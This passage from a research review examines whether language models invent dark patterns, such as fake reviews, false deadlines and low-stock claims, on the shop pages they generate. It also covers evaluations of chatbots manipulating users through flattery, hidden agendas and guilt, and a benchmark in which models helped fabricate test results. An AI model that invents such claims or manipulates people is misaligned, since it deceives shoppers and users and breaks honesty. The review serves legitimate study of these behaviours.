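Research on fake reviews has the same difficulty. *Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection* (Yao, Dai and colleagues, 2017) identified more than 10,000 deceptive Amazon reviews through social network analysis rather than from their text alone. Measures of "advertising speak" and writing complexity then helped a classifier tell deceptive reviews from truthful ones. Wording therefore carries some information about whether a review is honest, but the researchers needed evidence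 from outside the reviews to learn which features of the wording were informative.

### Why an automatic count would mislead

Software is good at recognising text that pressures shoppers. Yada and colleagues combined their 1,178 dark-pattern texts with 1,178 ordinary ones from the same shops, such as "International Shipping Policy", and trained several classifiers to separate them. The best, a version of the language model RoBERTa, was right 97.5% of the time. Of the texts it flagged, 98.4% really were dark patterns (its precision), and it flagged 96.7% of all the dark patterns (its recall). Simpler classifiers that only count words were right at least 95.4% of the time, so the phrases must be highly formulaic.

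Other detectors do about as well on their own tests. *Detecting Deceptive Dark Patterns in E-commerce Platforms* (2024) reports 96% accuracy at sorting shop text into eight classes, including urgency, scarcity and social proof. *Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns* (Nayak, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an F1 score of 0.93 for a different set of patterns, but its system works from screenshots, which a text corpus doesn't contain.

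A more basic problem is that half of the texts in Yada and colleagues' test were dark patterns, while in a corpus dark patterns are rare. When they are rare, most of the texts that even a good classifier flags are false positives.

Suppose that 0.5% of the pages in a corpus contain one of the tactics, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In a million pages, 5,000 contain the tactic and the classifier finds 4,500 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 995,000, which is 19,900 pages. Only 4,500 of the 24,400 flagged pages are true cases, or about 18%. In general, if *p* is the share of pages with the tactic, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other pages that it wrongly flags, the share of flagged pages that are true cases is

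$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

The 2% assumption is reasonable. Yada and colleagues' precision and recall imply that their best classifier wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the ordinary texts. At that rate, in text where one segment in 1,100 is a dark pattern, only about 5% of the segments it flagged would be dark patterns.

In the million-page example, an auditor who reported the raw count would put the share of affected pages at 2.4%, almost five times the true share. Subtracting the expected false alarms helps only if the auditor knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the auditor assumes 2% and the real rate is 2.5%, the corrected estimate is 1.1%, twice the true share. If the real rate is 1.5%, the estimate falls below zero.

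Reading a sample of the flagged pages by hand is safer. A thousand of them would give a decent estimate of what share were flagged correctly. Finding the pages the classifier missed takes much more work. There are 500 of them among 975,600 unflagged pages, so a reader would have to go through about 2,000 pages to find one.

An easier improvement is to search only where the tactics are common. If all the affected pages in the example are product pages, and product pages are 11.5% of the corpus, then 4.3% of product pages are affected. With the same error rates, 67% of the alarms would be correct. But the false alarm rate would probably rise, because honest sales copy resembles dark patterns more than a news article does. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) lists legitimate but assertive marketing pop-ups among the main false alarms in tests of a detector for whole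 web pages. If the classifier wrongly flagged 7% of honest product pages instead of 2%, only 37% of its alarms would be correct.

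## Do models put these tactics into web pages without being asked?

Models often add these tactics when the request includes a sales goal. Without one, there is much less evidence that they add urgency, scarcity or social proof. In two audits, researchers asked language models for shop pages without requesting dark patterns. One audit found that invented discounts, deadlines and testimonials became common when the prompt included a sales goal. The other found "deceptive designs" in over half of the page components, even when the prompt set no goal, but most of these involved colour, emphasis or missing information.

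### A shoe shop in three versions

Krauß and colleagues recruited 20 people who knew some web development and gave them a fictional client, a small company that sells well-known sneakers and one shoe of its own, "The Schu". Each participant built a working page with the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o at the time. Ten built a product catalogue, and ten built a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. They then asked ChatGPT twice for changes that would get more customers to prefer The Schu or to sign up for the newsletter.

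Participants wrote their own prompts, and the researchers kept only sessions in which the prompts were neutral. A neutral prompt could not mention a design element such as a button, tell ChatGPT what to do with one, or use words like "force". The researchers kept 20 of the 50 sessions, having also rejected some for missing files or signs of a bot. The remaining prompts could still be pushy, as when one participant asked ChatGPT to make people "more tempted to sign up".

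Three of the researchers then jointly coded the first and last page from each session, using Gray and colleagues' catalogue of dark patterns.

| Pattern | First versions | Final versions |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 0 | 18 |
| Visual prominence (e.g. a pulsing or oversized product) | 4 | 17 |
| Limited-time message | 0 | 11 |
| Testimonial | 0 | 11 |
| Low-stock message | 0 | 7 |
| High-demand message | 0 | 6 |
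| Own product listed first | 3 | 6 |
| Countdown timer | 0 | 2 |
| Eight other patterns | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 8 | 101 |

Six of the 20 first versions contained a dark pattern, and none contained urgency, scarcity or social proof. All 20 final versions contained at least one dark pattern, with a mean of 5 and a maximum of 9. Catalogues averaged 6 and checkouts averaged 3. One catalogue began with a single dark pattern, a banner that moved up and down to catch the eye. Its final version had nine, including fake reviews, low-stock messages and a table that listed an exact price for The Schu but only a vague price range for its competitors.

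The mean of 5 depends on some generous coding. Krauß and colleagues added four patterns of their own to the catalogue, including discounts and listing the client's product first, and they admit that these are arguable. Without them, the mean drops to about 3.6. That still leaves 37 instances of urgency, scarcity and social proof, and ChatGPT had no facts to support any of them. The researchers note that it made up all the data on the pages, including the prices.

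The study has no control group in which people asked twice for some other improvement, such as a clearer layout. Some of the increase may therefore come from asking for improvements of any kind, since these requests can make the page longer and leave more room for dark patterns. Still, a request for a clearer layout is unlikely to produce a low-stock warning, so the sales goal was probably the main cause.

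To check other models, the researchers gave the prompts from five sessions to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ChatGPT's final pages in those sessions had 30 dark patterns in total, Claude's had 22 and Gemini's had 5. Ten of Claude's 22 were limited-time messages, timers, low-stock messages or testimonials, compared with one of Gemini's 5. Gemini's total is low partly because it sometimes proposed changes without putting them into the code. The results make it unlikely that only ChatGPT behaves this way, but five sessions are too few to rank the models, especially as the researchers chose them for their unusually high or low counts with ChatGPT.

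### Without a sales goal

*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, directly varied the goal given to the models. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the code for 15 kinds of shop component, such as a search panel, a basket or a membership form. In the business condition, the instructions included nine rules such as "Maximize sales and revenue". In the user condition, they included seven rules about usability, such as giving clear feedback. The baseline had neither set of rules. Each model made each component six times in each condition, which gave 1,080 components.

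Of these, 55.8% contained at least one deceptive design, and 30.6% contained two or more. The share with at least one was 68.3% in the business condition, 52.5% in the baseline and 46.7% in the user condition. Only the business condition differed significantly from the baseline. Among the four models, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate (46.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest (60.7%).

The choice of components partly explains why the rate was 52.5% with no stated goal, even though 14 of the first versions of the shoe shop had no dark patterns. Deceptive designs appeared in all 72 banners for current deals, 95.8% of membership sign-ups, and 81.9% each of account-creation forms and membership cancellations, but in only 5.6% of search panels and 6.9% of order-tracking components. A request for a banner with "current deals" implies a sales goal, and because the prompt included no deals, the model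 had to invent them.

The two audits also found different things. Chen and colleagues recorded 1,061 instances of deceptive design. Of these, 671 were interface interference and only 149 were social engineering, the strategy that includes urgency, scarcity and social proof. Of those 149, 47 were messages that play on loss or guilt, mostly to stop people cancelling a membership, so at most about 100 used urgency, scarcity or social proof.

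The baseline had 31 fewer instances of social engineering than the business condition. If the user condition had about as many as the baseline, the baseline had around 40 in 360 components, including the cancellation messages. So these models sometimes used social engineering when nobody had set a sales goal, but much less often than the headline rate suggests.

The business rules mainly changed how the components looked. They added 210 dark-pattern instances to the baseline's 294, and 175 of the added instances were interface interference. In the shoe shop, by contrast, the sales goal led to discounts, deadlines and reviews. Chen and colleagues suspect that a whole page gives a model more room for persuasive extras than a single component does. They never saw customer endorsements in their components, for instance, probably because a search panel has no natural place for them.

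### A missing close button

The most common deceptive design in the larger audit was the use of colour to encourage an action, typically a vivid red or green button, with 226 instances. Another 114 instances were hidden information, such as a sign-up form with an email field but no privacy policy explaining how the shop will use the address. A missing policy is a defect on a finished site, but a developer who asks for one component may have the policy elsewhere on the page.

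Chen and colleagues also counted 109 sign-in and registration forms that people could not avoid because they appeared over the page and had no close button. In 31 cases there was "no way back", for example because a basket had no way to remove an item.

Whether such a form traps anyone depends on when it appears, which a still image doesn't show. The researchers therefore had each model describe its design, including what makes the component appear and what people can do with it, and labelled these descriptions along with the code. This helped them notice problems they would otherwise have missed, but it also means that some of the deception they found is only in the descriptions. For example, a model explained that red would "create urgency or excitement", but a customer would see only a red button.

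Models' descriptions of their own designs are also unreliable. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compared 120 interfaces built by five page-building tools with what the tools wrote about their designs. The interfaces lacked about 25% of the stated design choices, and 34% of those about how the interface should work. The tools and tasks differed from those in Chen and colleagues' study, so these rates don't apply directly to the components coded there. But they suggest that some of the traps described there would not have worked as described.

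The same study suggests that many buttons could be missing for reasons unrelated to selling. Its prompts implied certain functional principles of good design without stating them, and four of the five tools implemented 6% or fewer of those principles. Tools that leave out so much useful functionality will sometimes leave out a close button too.

The newer definition of a dark pattern ignores intent, so the missing button still counts, because it keeps the customer from leaving whether or not the omission was deliberate. But an omission is poor evidence that a model has learned a sales tactic. A line such as "Only 3 left" is better evidence, because the model had to add it.

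After an early round with a lot of disagreement, the annotators wrote a handbook, and their agreement then averaged 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They counted only patterns that at least two of them had marked. The high agreement means that they applied the same broad definition consistently, but the definition may still be too broad for the question of manipulation. Krauß and colleagues coded in joint sessions and resolved each disagreement through discussion, so their study has no comparable score.

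### Compared with shops that people build

Neither audit gave human designers the same task, so we don't know whether models use these tactics more than people do. Chen and colleagues did compare their results with Mathur and colleagues' 2019 survey, after sorting its findings into the same five strategies. The table gives each strategy's share of all dark patterns found. The shoe shop column comes from Krauß and colleagues' counts for the final versions.

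| Strategy | Generated components | Generated shoe-shop pages | Real shops, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | 63.2% | 30% | 5.6% |
| Forced action | 15.3% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Social engineering | 14.0% | 56% | 91.0% |
| Obstruction | 3.4% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Sneaking | 3.4% | 4% | 1.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are more likely than human designers to steer people through visual presentation. Their comparison with Mathur and colleagues' survey can't support that, because the survey's method was to search for text, which would have missed most red buttons and absent privacy policies, however common these were in real shops. The survey also covered mainly product pages, baskets and checkouts, while the generated components included forms for joining and cancelling a membership. When models generate whole pages instead of components, the share of social engineering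 rises from 14% to 56%, so the mix of tactics depends heavily on what the researchers asked for.

It would be just as misleading to compare the 55.8% of components with the 11.1% of shops that had a dark pattern in the survey. For a fair baseline, researchers would give web developers the same brief, then have annotators code both sets of pages without knowing who made them. Developers told to raise sales might well add a countdown too. In the shoe-shop study, 17 of the 20 participants were satisfied or very satisfied with ChatGPT's design. When the researchers asked directly about its morality, only four criticised the fake reviews, the needless urgency or similar tricks.

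### What ChatGPT wrote about its designs

ChatGPT usually explained its changes, and Krauß and colleagues analysed the replies that came with the final pages. They counted 18 appeals to incentives such as discounts, 16 to social proof, 15 to time pressure and 5 to scarcity. Every reply combined at least three persuasive strategies. In one, ChatGPT described its methods as "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". In another, it proposed a timer or a message such as "Only a few left!" to "create a fear of missing out". In a third, it justified a claim of over 10,000 sales by saying that people often follow what others buy.

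These explanations are weak evidence about what happened inside the model, since a model can produce a plausible reason after the fact. But they show that ChatGPT could connect each tactic with its effect on customers, and that it presented the effect as an advantage.

The models gave almost no warnings. Sixteen of the 20 sessions contained nothing that could be read as one. In another, ChatGPT suggested ticking the newsletter box in advance and added that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". The other three had only hints, such as a suggestion to adjust the reviews to match real feedback "if available". In the check on other models, Gemini gave no warnings. Claude gave one, advising the user to consider ethics and legal compliance, but only after it had built a page with what it called "several aggressive tactics" to get more sign-ups.

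### Did the models copy this from the web?

Both audits suggest that the tactics come from training data. Chen and colleagues write that models "inevitably reflect" the biases in text from the internet. In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (2026), Lin calls the idea "inheritance of harm" and argues that models may treat manipulative designs as standard because the web is full of them.

The audits don't test whether training data causes this, because they compared prompts, components and finished models but never varied the training data. The developers of most of these models also don't publish their corpora. The question is open even for harmless features of style. Shin, Gao and colleagues note in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* that generative AI often reproduces the dominant conventions in its training data, but that it is unclear how far this extends to web design.

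The results contain one indirect clue in favour of copying. In the 2019 survey of real shops, countdown timers outnumbered vague limited-time messages, such as "ends soon", by 393 to 88. On the generated shoe-shop pages, limited-time messages outnumbered timers by 11 to 2, although ChatGPT was free to write the scripts that a timer needs. Chen and colleagues also noticed that their components very rarely included messages about what other shoppers were doing, which are common in real shops. Common Crawl tends to miss both timers and activity messages because it doesn't run scripts. We would therefore expect a model that learned about shops from crawled text to produce mostly messages written directly into the page.

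Code length could also explain this pattern. A typed message takes one line and a working timer takes many, so a model might prefer the message regardless of where it learned the tactic. Chen and colleagues also excluded scripts from their components, and 13 deadlines and timers are far too few to be strong evidence.

ChatGPT's explanations suggest that it learned these tactics mainly from text about selling, rather than from shop pages. Marketing guides and articles that criticise dark patterns explain that scarcity makes customers decide faster, while a shop just writes "Only 3 left". ChatGPT's replies read much more like such advice than like a product page. If so, a developer could remove every shop page from a corpus and still train a model that recommends fake urgency.

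ChatGPT may also have used these tactics with little imitation of any kind. Its task was to increase sales or sign-ups, and it may simply have applied what it had learned from some source about deadlines and discounts doing so. This explanation fits the shoe-shop study well, since instances of urgency, scarcity and social proof rose from zero to 37 after the participants asked for more customers. It also fits the rise from 52.5% to 68.3% in the larger audit. It doesn't explain the 52.5% itself, but much of that involves colour, missing information and missing buttons, which need a different explanation anyway.

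The wording of the prompts also matters, because Chen and colleagues told every model to make the component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website". If real shops use dark patterns, a model that includes them is following its instructions. The baseline therefore partly measures whether models can produce dark patterns, and only partly whether they tend to. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the shoe-shop task, which contained no such instruction.

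### Placeholders that nobody replaces

Web developers often fill mock-ups with dummy text that they replace before the site opens. A generated testimonial could be seen the same way, as no more a lie than "lorem ipsum". This objection is reasonable, and neither audit can fully rule it out. Chen and colleagues even told their models not to use "general placeholder text", so a model that obeyed had to write specific prices, ratings and offers for a shop that didn't exist.

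Models could clearly mark the details they invent, though. *LandingAgent* (2026) describes a system that generates landing pages, the pages visitors reach from an advert or a link. Its instructions forbid invented figures that look real, such as "12.4%" or "$4,820". If the client hasn't supplied a number, the system has to use a placeholder like "00%" or "$0,000", which no reader would mistake for a fact. ChatGPT's fake reviews for The Schu weren't marked as invented, and in most sessions ChatGPT didn't mention that anything needed replacing.

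Some invented text reaches live sites. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) traces names that language models often give invented people, including Marcus Chen and Elena Vasquez. Both appear as satisfied customers on a cybersecurity company's testimonials page, along with Priya Sharma, whose first name is another that models often use. A digital agency's site has similar testimonials, with portraits from a service that generates fake user profiles. A page that features several of these names together is suspicious, though real people have them too. The examples don't show how often this happens, or whether the site owners knew that the customers were invented.

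Placeholder text still misleads shoppers if nobody replaces it. The placeholder defence is more convincing when the question is whether the model tends to deceive, because a model that invents a review to fill a mock-up may have no such tendency when it has real information.

An auditor could test this by stating the facts in the prompt, for example that the warehouse holds 400 pairs, the sale has no end date and the shop has no reviews yet. If the model still writes "Only 3 left", the claim contradicts the prompt and can't be excused as placeholder text or realistic style. If the false claims mostly disappear, the placeholder explanation was largely right. Running the same prompts with and without a sales goal would show how much the goal adds. The two audits gave the models no such facts, so their results fit either outcome.

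### Newer models

Both audits tested models that are now old. The shoe-shop study used versions from 2024, and the four models in the larger audit date from early 2025 or before. Nobody appears to have repeated either audit with models from 2026. Lin has proposed a suitable audit, which has no results yet, of 600 designs from three kinds of page-building tool, such as Cursor, v0 and Framer. The prompts would range from neutral requests, through requests for more conversions, to an explicit request to make cancelling as hard as possible.

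The nearest recent evidence comes from *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on software work. In half of the scenarios, the user openly asked for help misleading someone, for example by fabricating test results or hiding a security flaw. With no reward or pressure added to the prompt, the models helped 64.3% of the time. In the other half, the user demanded something impossible, such as proving with a handful of tests that a program had no defects. In 49.9% of these cases, the models recognised the problem but still presented the goal as achievable.

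Given the 64.3% figure, many 2026 models would probably write fake reviews for a client who asked for them, but the figure is weak evidence of what they do unasked. The 49.9% figure is more relevant because nobody in those scenarios requested deception, although the person misled was the one giving the instructions, not a customer as on a shop page. Liu and colleagues also put answers in a separate category when the model had failed to notice the problem. An audit of shop pages could similarly separate a model that invents a stock count to fill a gap from one that has the true count and writes a lower one.

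## Do chatbots use these tactics on the people they talk to?

Chatbots seem to rarely use false urgency or scarcity in conversation, even when researchers give them a hidden goal. Hardly anyone has tested for social proof. Tests mostly find other kinds of manipulation, such as flattery, appeals to fear and guilt, hidden agendas and attempts to keep people talking. These may do more harm than a fake countdown, but they are weaker evidence that a model has learned from marketing, because they are less typical of shop pages.

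### How researchers measure manipulation

In the cheapest tests, researchers send a chatbot a single prompt, and another language model, known as a judge, decides whether the reply is manipulative. Some tactics take several turns to develop, so other tests have a language model play the user in a longer conversation. The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, for instance, tests whether one model will try to persuade another on harmful topics. Only experiments with people can show whether a chatbot changes what anybody believes or does, but they cost more, and researchers can't ethically expose people to the worst tactics.

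The chatbot's instructions matter as much as the method. They may give it no goal except to help, a hidden goal such as steering someone towards one product, or a hidden goal plus an order to manipulate. To measure whether a chatbot tends to manipulate, rather than whether it can, researchers need to leave out the order to manipulate, and ideally the hidden goal too.

### Single prompts

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral with 660 prompts, each targeting one of six dark patterns. The researchers wrote some of the prompts by hand and had language models generate more from these examples. Three judge models read each of the 9,240 replies.

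| Pattern | What the judges looked for | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A summary or rephrasing that changes the meaning of the original | 79% | 52%, 94% |
| User retention | Attempts to build a friendship with the user | 77% | 41%, 97% |
| Harmful generation | Willingness to produce harmful text, such as misinformation | 55% | 15%, 86% |
| Anthropomorphization | Suggestions that the chatbot is a person | 35% | 1%, 76% |
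| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 1%, 64% |
| Sycophancy | Dishonesty that reinforces the user's opinions | 13% | 1%, 32% |

On average, 48% of replies contained the pattern that the prompt targeted. Model averages ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The rates are high partly because Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to draw out the patterns, so the results are closer to a measure of capability than of propensity.

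The six patterns don't include urgency, scarcity or social proof, so a model could invent a deadline in every conversation without raising its score. Kran and colleagues based their list mainly on the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, which gain more from customers' loneliness than from false claims about stock. The list does include "sneaking", but the term has a different meaning here than in research on shops, where it refers to hidden fees.

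Brand bias is the closest of the six tactics to marketing. One example is a Meta model that prefers Meta's Llama when asked to rank chatbots. The rate of brand bias was 1% for Mistral 7B and 64% for GPT-4. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the models' replies alone can't establish that. The web probably contains far more praise for GPT-4 than for Mistral 7B, so models that just repeated common opinion could show a similar gap.

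### With and without a hidden goal

In the Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues included false urgency or scarcity among eight manipulative cues. They also generated conversations in which the model had no side to argue for and only had to help someone reach a decision. The judge found a manipulative cue in 1.9% of those replies.

That is the best available estimate of how often this model manipulates unasked, but it may be too high because language models played the people in these conversations. The model manipulated the same simulated people more than twice as often as it did real people, both when it was told to manipulate (64.5% versus 30.3%) and when it was given a covert goal (22.3% versus 8.8%). Akbulut and colleagues suspect that simulated people behave differently in conversation.

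False urgency and scarcity can account for only part of these rates, since fear, guilt and attacks on other groups were the most common cues with real people. The study's definition of false urgency also covers pressure from "a limited timeframe" or a sense of scarcity, which is broad enough that a judge could flag a true deadline.

However, Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in conversations about public policy, because they had checked their judge only on that subject. They did not count cues in the conversations where people chose between two investment funds or two food supplements, although a line such as "this offer ends soon" would fit much better there than in an argument about high-speed rail. A low rate of false urgency in policy debates is therefore weak evidence about conversations in which someone might buy something.

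### A test with consumer advice

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on a wider range of subjects. Its 1,000 scenarios include 200 about consumer advice. In one of the examples used to generate these, a price-conscious shopper can't decide between a new smartwatch and last year's model, which is on promotion. GPT-4o played the person asking for advice, and each conversation lasted four turns. A separate GPT-4o judge scored 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10.

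The tested model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. Before each reply, it had to write private notes on how it would pursue the goal, and the judge read these notes as well. This setup is very different from ordinary use. A model that has to plan how to influence someone whose weaknesses it knows will probably manipulate more than a model that is only asked a question.

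Even so, false urgency averaged less than 1 point out of 10. The definition included groundless panic about time limits, scarce resources and missed opportunities, so it covered more than shop tactics. Three other strategies averaged more than 3 points:

- winning trust through flattery and excessive empathy
- appearing to share the user's goals while working towards another
- pretending to be neutral or uncertain while steering the user

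This is probably the best evidence that shop tactics don't transfer readily to conversation. The models had an incentive and plenty of encouragement, but they mostly used other methods. The low score is also more convincing because the judge was instructed not to give a zero lightly and to count even one unnecessary sentence of empathy.

But an average can hide a minority of serious cases. If false urgency scored 5 in 15% of conversations and 0 in the rest, the average would be only 0.75. Most of the scenarios were also unrelated to shopping, and many of the hidden goals may not have involved a purchase. None of the 15 strategies was social proof, so the test didn't measure whether models invent satisfied customers.

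The results also varied a lot between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 out of 150 across all the strategies, significantly more than the other nine. GPT-5.4 was in the lower group, although people rated its answers about as highly as those of the four in the higher group, so a model can be very capable without manipulating as much as its rivals.

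Yue and colleagues then changed the instructions for two of the models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores fell by 1.41 points for encouraging dependence and 1.03 for emotional blackmail. When they instead pressured it to achieve a particular outcome, the two scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. With GPT-5.4, neither change made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted. So at least some models manipulate much more or less depending on the operator's instructions, even though their pretraining data stays the same.

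The newest models in these studies, such as Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus, were available by May 2026. DarkBench's newest models are from 2024, and developers have released several generations since then, so none of these scores give a current ranking.

### Shop tactics and chat tactics

A chatbot can manipulate people in ways that a product page can't, because it can respond to what they write. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, lists 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots. They include "fake social proof" and "pressured selling", which covers limited-time offers and repeated sales pitches.

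The list doesn't show that chatbots commonly use either tactic. Joshi and colleagues built it by reviewing earlier catalogues of dark patterns and looking for examples, so it contains no measured rates. They write that chatbots "may" use pressured selling, for instance by recommending a paid subscription. Their example of fake social proof is a message from the companion app Replika that "millions have already met their AI soulmates". Smaller text beside it lists the number of people who have joined as 10 million. The message is the company's advertising, and the chatbot didn't say it to anyone.

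Another example is closer to a sales tactic in conversation. Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that they couldn't open without paying. The chatbot then wrote, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together." This combines the familiar sales technique of a locked preview with pretended affection. But the company decided what to put behind the paywall, so the example is weak evidence of what the model would do by itself.

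The next table sorts the tactics by where people usually encounter them. The DarkBench percentages in the right-hand column come from prompts designed to produce the behaviour.

| Tactic | Usual setting | Results in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency or scarcity | Shops | Below 1 out of 10 in CogManip. Less common than fear, guilt or attacks on other groups in the policy conversations of Akbulut and colleagues |
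| Social proof | Shops | Not measured in DarkBench or CogManip. A related cue, pressure to conform, was also less common than those three in the policy conversations |
| Favouring a brand | Adverts | 29% in DarkBench |
| Flattery and unwarranted agreement | Mostly conversation | Flattery above 3 out of 10 in CogManip, sycophancy 13% in DarkBench |
| Pretended friendship or humanity | Conversation | 77% and 35% in DarkBench |

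Only the first three rows suggest marketing text as a source, and only weakly, because a model could have learned about deadlines and brands elsewhere. Flattery and pretended friendship more likely come from the many novels, forum posts and private-sounding conversations in pretraining data, or from post-training, which may reward replies that please people.

The division isn't perfect, since some tactics belong in both groups. In a study that Joshi and colleagues cite, companion chatbots used guilt or the fear of missing out in response to 37% of attempts to end a conversation. One companion app pleaded with a user not to "leave cruelly". Making users feel guilty for leaving resembles the confirmshaming buttons on shop pages, and hinting at what they will miss has the same purpose as a "last chance" banner. Still, when a companion begs someone to stay, stories about break-ups are at least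 as plausible a source.

ChatGPT uses a milder version of the hook. Joshi and colleagues show it ending an answer by teasing something it could reveal next if the user wants. Clickbait headlines do this too, so the habit could have come from commercial writing on the web, but it could equally have come from post-training that rewarded longer conversations. We can't tell which from an example of the behaviour.

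### What people notice

People notice obvious selling more easily than flattery. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people 11 pairs of chatbot replies. One reply in each pair contained a dark pattern, and the other answered the same question without it. The researchers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative, without revealing how the replies differed.

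In one pair, a user asked what colour of light would help them fall asleep. Both replies recommended warm colours, and one also listed lamps with their prices. Thirty-one of the 34 participants recognized the product recommendations as manipulative. The same number objected to a chatbot that turned sexual in a role-play with a 14-year-old. But only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed a reply that was much longer than necessary.

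Some participants liked the manipulative reply. In another scenario, a chatbot praised a user for giving up their medication as part of a spiritual awakening, and one participant found this "heart-warming". Participants often missed a tactic when it looked like normal politeness or when they were concentrating on the task.

These numbers probably overstate how much people notice in everyday use. Participants saw a neutral reply beside each manipulative one, and they knew from the question what to look for. All of them were under 30 and used chatbots regularly, and many were studying computing or design. No scenario included a deadline, a low-stock warning or invented customers. An invented deadline might be harder to notice than a list of lamps, because it looks like useful information.

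If people readily object to adverts but enjoy flattery, commercial manipulation will be overrepresented in their complaints. Researchers therefore can't rely on users' reports to find out which tactics chatbots use most.

### Do the tactics work?

Because a tactic can be common without being effective, the Google DeepMind study also tested whether people's views and actions changed. First, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India gave an opinion on a policy, divided money between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two supplements. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while others read a set of cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. Afterwards, people gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment for the study.

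Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after talking to the model with the odds after reading the cards. A value of 1 means no difference. With only a covert goal, the model got 41.7% of people in the finance task to move much further towards the option they already preferred. The cards did so for 16.8%, which gives an odds ratio of

$$\frac{0.417 / 0.583}{0.168 / 0.832} \approx 3.5$$

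In each cell of the table, the first number is for the model given only a covert goal, and the second is for the model told to manipulate.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the same view more strongly | 1.39, 1.46 | 3.53, 4.76 | 0.73, 1.04 |
| Changed sides | 1.83, 2.10 | 3.05, 3.44 | 0.79, 1.42 |
| Agreed to a first step, such as signing a petition | 1.25, 1.34 | 1.16, 1.20 | 1.05, 1.07 |
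| Committed money | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.38, 1.52 | 1.02, 1.16 |

The model often changed people's opinions about policy and investments, but it had less effect on what they did. It had little success with supplements, the task most like shopping. The cards in that task were unusually persuasive, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they contained what looked like reviews from other people. If so, invented social proof on a card did about as well as a conversation with Gemini 3 Pro, although the tasks also differed in their subjects and cards.

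In the policy task, telling the model to manipulate people more than tripled the share of its replies with a manipulative cue, but made no significant difference to any outcome. Most of the model's influence there must have come from something else, such as its arguments or people's ability to ask it questions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. This doesn't prove that they backfired, since the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

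A second experiment found a similar gap between tactics and effects. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, sometimes a commercial one, such as convincing people that paid mental health tools work better than free ones. The researchers applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, but the scores didn't correlate with how much people's beliefs changed.

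A high manipulation score is therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot influences people. The score can still be useful for studying what models learn, because a model that copies a sales tactic has learned it even if the tactic doesn't work on anyone.

### How reliable are the judges?

Most of these rates depend on how a language model, used as a judge, classifies manipulation. Such judges do well on clear cases. The Google DeepMind judge was right on 94.8% of examples that experts had labelled. But it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time, little better than chance, on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

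Human raters didn't provide a firm standard either. Akbulut and colleagues had experts label some of the hard cases and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. The experts' agreement with the judge was only 0.15, and their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly worse than chance. People don't agree about where persuasion becomes manipulation, and a better judge model won't resolve that disagreement.

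The judge's errors matter most when manipulation is rare. Its accuracy, precision (92.8%) and recall (93.8%) on the clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the clean ones. When Gemini 3 Pro had no goal, the judge flagged 1.9% of its replies, so all of those flags could be mistakes and the true rate might be close to zero.

A different weakness of the judge in CogManip is that its scores agree only moderately with people's. Yue and colleagues had people score 1,680 of the conversations and, after adjusting for some people scoring more severely than others, found a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's scores. The two sets of scores therefore share only about a fifth of their variation, though Yue and colleagues call the result strong evidence that the judge is reliable. This level of agreement supports broad comparisons, such as flattery being more common than false urgency,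 much better than it supports small differences between models.

Judges may also rate models from their own developer more favorably. Kran and colleagues used judges from three developers and found that Google's judge rated brand bias in Google's models as less serious than the other two did. CogManip used only GPT-4o as a judge, which OpenAI makes, as it does GPT-5.4. Some of GPT-5.4's advantage could therefore come from the judge, though the results don't show that it does.

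False urgency and scarcity are easier to check than most forms of manipulation, because they involve claims that can be compared with the facts. A researcher could give a chatbot the true stock figure and see whether it tells a customer something else.

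## Do AI agents that sell or negotiate use these tactics?

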